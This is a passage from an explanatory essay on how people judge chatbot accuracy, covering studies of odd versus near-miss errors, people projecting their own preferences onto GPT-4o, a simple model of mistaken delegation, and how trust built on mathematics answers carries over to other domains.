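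Belief in the accuracy of Dewey, a chatbot, fell 80% more among people who saw it give odd answers than among those who saw near misses. Afterwards, 39% of the odd-answer group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the near-miss group. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the odd-answer group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the near-miss group (about 15) had used the chatbot. Because these numbers are so small, the difference in link choice is stronger evidence.

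Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the larger fall was unwarranted, because parents rate most of Dewey's answers as highly useful and an odd mismatch shows only how its matching works. That is right if bad chatbots produce odd mismatches no more often than good ones do. They studied only one chatbot, so they can't tell whether this is true, and a user comparing several chatbots might learn something about their quality from a strange reply.

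The programmer might make the same error about a general chatbot. Models that passed a business-school exam have miscounted the letters in a word, a mistake no colleague with an MBA would make. If she judged the chatbot as she would judge a colleague, she would trust it less with mathematics because of a mistake that has little to do with the subject.

### Expecting an AI to choose as you would

People also expect an AI to share their preferences when a question has no right answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) had people make economic decisions that involved risk, waiting for money, generosity and strategy. The participants then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for close predictions. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Each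 person's prediction also leaned towards their own choice. People who had used AI more were no more accurate, and the researchers found no evidence that their predictions leaned any less towards their own choices.

In a simplified version of the model that He and colleagues use, a person's ideal choice differs from the average person's by $\theta$, and an AI without biases of its own always makes the average choice. Delegating to it costs her $\theta^2$. If she projects a share $\rho$ of her own preferences onto the AI, she expects to lose only $(1-\rho)^2\theta^2$. Let $K$ be what deciding for herself would cost her in effort and error. She delegates when the expected loss is below $K$, and this is a mistake when the true loss is above it, that is, when

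$$\sqrt K<|\theta|<\frac{\sqrt K}{1-\rho}.$$

When $\rho$ is one half, people delegate wrongly if their preferences are between $\sqrt K$ and $2\sqrt K$ away from the average. People with more unusual preferences are safer, because they can see that the AI won't choose as they would.

A programmer who has seen a chatbot solve equations may extend her trust to its career advice. If she would accept a lower salary for more interesting work, she may assume that the chatbot gave that preference its proper weight when it recommended a start-up. No record of solving equations would show whether it did.

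### Hundreds of answers instead of one

None of these experiments measures the programmer's own inference. Vafa and colleagues showed people one answer at a time, whereas she has seen hundreds over months, and they left the question of how single updates add up for later work. If the chatbot had solved 150 of her 200 problems, when the average model would have solved 110, her estimate for medicine should have risen from 55% to about 68%. A user who dismisses every answer as irrelevant to medicine makes only a small error each time but ends up 13 points too low. A user who forms one overall impression, as people did with the scripted assistant, might end up well above 68%.

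The systems in these studies were also either scripts or models from 2024 or earlier, and people's expectations may have changed since. Researchers could get direct evidence by asking people to estimate a current model's accuracy on medical questions before and after they use it for mathematics, then comparing both estimates with its measured accuracy. They would need a control group that didn't use it for mathematics to show how much of the change came from trust transfer.
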